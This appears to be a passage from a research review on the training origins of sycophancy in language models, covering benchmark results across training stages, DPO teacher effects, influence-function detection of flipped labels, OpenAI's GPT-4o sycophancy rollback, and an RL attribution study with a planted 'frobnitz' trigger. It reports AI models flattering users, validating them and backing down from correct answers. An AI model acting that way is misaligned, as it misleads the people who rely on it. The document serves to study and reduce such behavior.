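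Agreement is also often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to HH-RLHF and two other datasets of human choices, and used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

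| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, showed the opposite pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data does not show a general preference for flattery. They add that a model could still learn to associate agreement with reward even if most of the agreement in its training data is deserved.

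Many developers now use language models instead of people as judges. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used such a judge to train a small Llama model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness than when the instructions de-emphasized them. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

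### Sycophancy at every stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences*, published in November 2026, tests the usual explanation by following three open model families through training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion, built on Meta's Llama 3.1). The researchers ran three benchmarks on the models from each stage.

SycEval asked each model 500 math questions and 500 medical ones, then argued for a specific wrong answer whenever the model was right. The arguments ranged from simple disagreement to a made-up citation. SycEval measures backing down as the share of these challenges after which the model's answer was wrong.

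The benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with a user's opinions. In each item, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model which of two positions it supports. The score is the share of clear answers that take the user's side, so 50% is neutral.

ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, or protecting the user's self-image. It includes requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A judge model checks whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the situation. The score in the table averages four of these measures:

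| Benchmark | Model | After pre-training | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
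| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

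Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, whose score rose on every benchmark. The results are therefore consistent with preference training mattering for some models but not others, depending on their data.

The 92% figure also understates the importance of the later stages, because it includes the part of each score that isn't sycophancy. On the opinion benchmark, Olmo 3 scored 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above at the end, so after SFT it was only 68% of its final distance from neutral. Training after pre-training raised its score by 21.9 points in total, of which SFT contributed 8.0, preference training 2.2 and the final reinforcement learning stage 11.7. That last stage rewards answers that pass an automatic correctness check, and the researchers do not explain why it made the model side with users more often.

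The evidence that SFT increases sycophancy is strongest on ELEPHANT, where it raised scores by far the most of any training stage for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. On open requests for advice, Olmo 3 validated the user's feelings in 26% of answers before SFT and 84% after it. People answering the same requests did so 19% of the time. Many of the pre-trained models' answers were incoherent, and the ELEPHANT scores in the table exclude them. For Olmo 3, this left 15% to 36% of answers, depending on the dataset.

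On SycEval, by contrast, all three models scored highest before SFT. A pre-trained model may change its answer because it is continuing a text in which someone has supplied a different one, not because it tends to please the user. SmolLM3 has an extra checkpoint after mid-training, where it scored only 24.5%, and SFT then more than doubled that score.

The ELEPHANT average also hides opposite changes within Olmo 3, because it includes validation but not indirectness or acceptance of the poster's framing. On Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, preference training increased validation from 74% to 88% and indirectness from 66% to 84%, but reduced acceptance of the poster's framing from 88% to 71%.

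#### The same comparison for Gemini

The Gemini models mentioned earlier, which received only SFT after pre-training, also suggest this, since they scored much like the released versions. Google DeepMind also compared the two kinds of model on 50,000 prompts from real users, using judge models to flag unwanted behaviors in the answers. Many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

Because of this similarity, Google DeepMind plans to intervene at the SFT stage. It does not claim that the result holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini. One reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning might be ineffective at improving safety. If so, the similarity would reflect how Google trains Gemini more than how important SFT is in general.

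### Scoring the training data by projection

*Don't Blame The Preferences* looks for the data that might be responsible by measuring how strongly each dataset activates a sycophancy direction. This direction is the average difference between the model's activations on the sycophantic answer and on the other answer, taken over 450 items from the opinion benchmark. The two answers differ only in a letter, A or B.

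They then scored each training example with the vector filter of Kowal and colleagues and subtracted the average score of all the training data they sampled for that model family, so a score of zero means the example is typical of the sample.

The average scores for SFT answers and for the preferred answers in preference data were close together:

| Model | SFT answers | Preferred answers | Preferred minus rejected | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
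|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| Olmo 3 | +0.052 | +0.066 | +0.020 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.014 | +0.001 | +0.021 | 7 |

The last column counts repeated passes through the data. Olmo 3, for example, trained twice on 2.15 million SFT examples and once on 260,000 preference pairs. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were also SFT datasets. The researchers conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

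#### What the direction detects

The highest-scoring datasets do not look especially sycophantic. For Olmo 3, they were two sets of math problems, a set of Python exercises and FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. In one typical math problem, a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cows and decides to weigh his own. The researchers note that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". Very short answers, which are common in FLAN, also tend to get extreme scores.

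Math problems could still make a model more sycophantic, since training data doesn't have to resemble the trait it produces. But the scores may also reflect style, and only retraining without these datasets could show whether they increase sycophancy.

The researchers tested whether the directions affect behavior by adding each one to its model's activations while the model answered 20 prompts, such as a request to praise a bad wedding toast. A judge's sycophancy rating, from 0 to 100, rose by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for Olmo 3. Subtracting the direction lowered Olmo 3's rating by 11 points, so the direction does affect that model's behavior. Strong steering also pushed models towards answering "Agree" even when the user disagreed with the statement, which suggests that the directions partly represent agreement in general.

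For Tülu 3, the dataset ranking depended heavily on which version of the model provided the direction and the activations. The rankings from the pre-trained and final versions had a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.91 for Olmo 3.

#### Why exposure is not the same as effect

Preference training teaches a model from the difference between two answers, so the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores is more relevant than the preferred answers' average score. The preferred answers scored higher in all three families, so this stage did push towards the direction. However, the gap was almost the same for Olmo 3, which became more sycophantic on all three benchmarks, and for Tülu 3, which did so on only one. The projection is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of preference training.

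The volume of SFT data is also weak evidence. If examples are redundant, the first few thousand may produce most of the trait and the next million may add little. The researchers sampled up to 400 examples from each SFT dataset regardless of its size, so the average for the stage does not reflect the mixture the model was trained on. They describe their projections as suggestive, not as proof of a cause.

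Preference training could even be responsible for sycophancy that first appears during SFT. Other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had usually gone through preference training, so their answers could pass on habits learned from human choices. As a first check, the researchers scored human replies from Reddit, which projected less onto the direction than either SFT or preference data. But people write differently from models, so the comparison is weak evidence about where the models' habits came from.

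The method cannot score the reinforcement learning stage, because the published data for that stage contains prompts and rewards but no answers. In Olmo 3, agreement with opinions increased most during this stage.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Blank and colleagues also studied Olmo 3 and found a much larger effect of preference training, which raised sycophancy from 12% to 32%. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" They measured sycophancy as the share of answers that changed from right to wrong.

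On SycEval, the same stage raised Olmo 3's score only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The strength of the challenges may explain much of the difference. Every SycEval challenge proposes a particular wrong answer, and Blank and colleagues found that this made every model give in more often. A model that already gives in to most challenges after SFT has less room to get worse. In both studies, Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to back down after its own preference training.

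#### The role of the teacher models

In about half of the pairs in Olmo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In nearly all the others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. The data does not record people's choices, so a taste for flattery among human raters cannot directly explain the increase.

Blank and colleagues suggest that the student learns the difference between the two teachers. DPO, the training method, treats the following quantity as the reward for an answer y:

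r(y) = β ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p is the probability the model in training gives the answer, p₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is a constant. If one teacher, C, writes all the preferred answers and another, R, writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)). Training then makes the model more like C and less like R in every way the two differ, including ways irrelevant to the prompts.

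They approximated this difference for sycophancy by ln(s_C / s_R), where s_C and s_R are the teachers' sycophancy rates. Qwen3-32B's rate was 22.5 times Qwen3-0.6B's, which gives a value of 3.1 for that pair. Across 15 students with different pairs of teachers, ln(s_C / s_R) accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

A gap in capability between the two teachers in each pair may explain part of the correlation. Both teachers always came from the same family, and larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so the more sycophantic teacher was usually also the larger and more capable one.

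An experiment on Tülu 3 gives stronger evidence that the answers matter. Much as in the swap tests on Gemini, Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's preference prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from the two Qwen models. Preference training on the new answers more than doubled the model's sycophancy, whereas training on the original answers had slightly reduced it.

The contrast between preferred and rejected answers also mattered. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 to imitate only the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO. Six other methods that learn by contrasting good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

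#### No visible preference for agreement

The pairs could still contain a subtle preference for agreement, so Blank and colleagues had a language model judge all of them. On the surface, the pairs train models to correct users. About 5.9% of preferred answers agreed with a position the user had taken, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time.

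Only 4% of the examples were multi-turn conversations, and a text search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In these, the user typically asked the model to update information it had missed, and both answers complied.

Blank and colleagues also tried to find the pairs that contribute most to sycophancy. They measured how much an instruction to be sycophantic would change a teacher model's probabilities for the two answers in each pair, and selected the 25,000 pairs where the instruction most favored the preferred answer. With Olmo 3's usual training settings, training on these pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs. The same method did find more potent examples in an older preference dataset, so it can find such pairs when a dataset contains them.

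#### How much of the data is enough

Sycophancy rose gradually as Blank and colleagues trained on more randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models, and it reached the full model's level at about 75,000 pairs. Until then, each additional batch increased sycophancy, as if the trait were spread across the pairs. Pairs beyond that number were largely redundant.

They infer that developers could remove more than 70% of the preference data without affecting sycophancy. This holds if the remaining 75,000 pairs all come from the two Qwen models. A random 75,000 of the full 260,000 would include only about 36,000 Qwen pairs, and the rest would mostly come from the half that GPT-4.1 judged, which has a weaker effect.

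These results suggest a remedy that does not require finding individual examples. Developers could choose teachers that are about equally sycophantic, or draw answers from a large pool of models. The evidence covers only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

### Detecting flipped labels

Attribution can find sycophantic preference data when the cause is a set of bad labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and reversed about 4% of the labels so that they favored the more sycophantic answer. They then trained a reward model, which learns to score answers from such pairs, by minimizing this loss:

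L = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is low when the model gives the preferred answer a much higher reward than the other answer. Influence functions estimated how each training pair affected the loss on 171 carefully chosen test pairs, in which the preferred answer was helpful and not sycophantic. A training pair that increases this loss is likely to have contributed to the model's sycophancy.

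The influence scores ranked a reversed pair above an unaltered one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and about 60% for simpler statistical methods. They also did better than asking GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful. However, the figure fell to 62% when the test pairs came from a different dataset.

A detector of this quality would still produce many false alarms. Suppose the scores of reversed and unaltered pairs both follow bell curves of the same width. If developers set the threshold to flag 10% of the unaltered pairs, the detector will catch about 31% of the reversed ones. Roughly 190 of the 1,630 flagged pairs would then be reversed.

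Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. However, this test looked for a bias towards long answers, which is easier to detect than sycophancy. Even a perfect detector of wrong labels would not help with Olmo 3, because most of its preference labels are reasonable when each pair is considered alone.

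### Two cases from OpenAI

Companies rarely explain what caused an unwanted behavior in a released model. OpenAI has done so twice, and both times it attributed the behavior mainly to reward signals rather than to particular training examples.

#### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

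OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

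Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main reward but 1.5 points higher on user feedback. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower overall. Now suppose three separate changes each shift 10 percentage points of the weight from the main reward to user feedback. With any one of these changes, the flattering answer still scores 0.25 points lower, but with all three it scores 0.25 points higher.

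Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. Removing any one of the three afterwards would eliminate the advantage of flattery, so each could look like the cause. The same difficulty arises in attribution when training examples interact.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe any retraining to test it. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but trials with users looked positive. If users like flattery, a trial that measures what they like will tend to favor a flattering model.

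The company also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. An effect like this comes from information in the conversation, so searching the training data for flattering examples might not reveal it.

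#### The goblins

The second habit was harmless and much easier to trace. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause.

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it.

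This pointed to the training for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

During training, mentions also rose in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in the answers with them, where the habit had been rewarded. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop then strengthened the habit, as answers from one round of training became SFT data for another. It found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

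In this case, investigators traced the habit to a cause by noticing that it appeared more often for some users than for others. But a habit's training examples are not always where the habit shows up most. By the time of GPT-5.5, ordinary SFT data contained examples of the habit, so removing the original reward would not have been enough. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words, but too late for GPT-5.5.

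Developers could investigate sycophancy with the same comparison, using each reward signal to score a flattering answer and a candid one and checking which scores higher. Flattery is harder to identify than mentions of goblins, which a text search can find, because someone has to judge whether praise for a poem, for example, is deserved.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples, called rollouts, which change as the model changes. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution methods can find the rollouts behind a behavior by planting a behavior with a known cause. A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer with "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". It first saw ten examples of this in SFT. Then, in the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement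 learning with GRPO, some rollouts containing "QZXBT" received extra reward.

In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The cause was therefore concentrated in the rewarded rollouts, which should make it easy to find.

#### Gradient size as a false signal

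About 40% of the rollouts that the attribution methods ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. But ranking rollouts by gradient size alone, with no reference to the behavior, did about as well, and in two of the three training runs it matched or beat the best attribution method.

The way GRPO calculates its updates explains this. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer i the following advantage:

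Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes the model more likely to give answers with a positive advantage. A group whose answers all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update. The planted bonus produced larger gradients at steps where it made rewards differ within groups. Gradient size therefore showed when the model was learning, but not what it learned.

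Nautiyal also stored only one combined gradient per step, so rollouts from the same step had identical scores. Within the early steps in which the model was learning, no method identified the rewarded rollouts noticeably better than chance.

#### Results that change between runs

A second test used a separate gradient for each rollout. The rollouts were new answers from a partly trained model, because the original ones were no longer available. This model already gave the planted answer most of the time, so answers without "QZXBT" also had low probability under the model. Ranking answers by this probability did at least as well as the gradient methods.

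After correcting for this, Nautiyal measured how often the gradient's direction ranked an answer with the behavior above one without it. Three training runs with the same settings gave 49%, 62% and 63%, where chance is 50%. A new sample of answers from the second model lowered its result from 62% to 53%. A developer who did only one run could conclude either that the method works or that it fails.

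Measuring the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone gave more consistent results. In all three runs, this gradient pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from real uses of the word. When a method uses the gradient of the whole rollout, the rest of a long answer may obscure this signal. Nautiyal suggests attributing behavior to particular tokens instead, but leaves open whether this would work for sycophancy, which can be spread over an entire answer.
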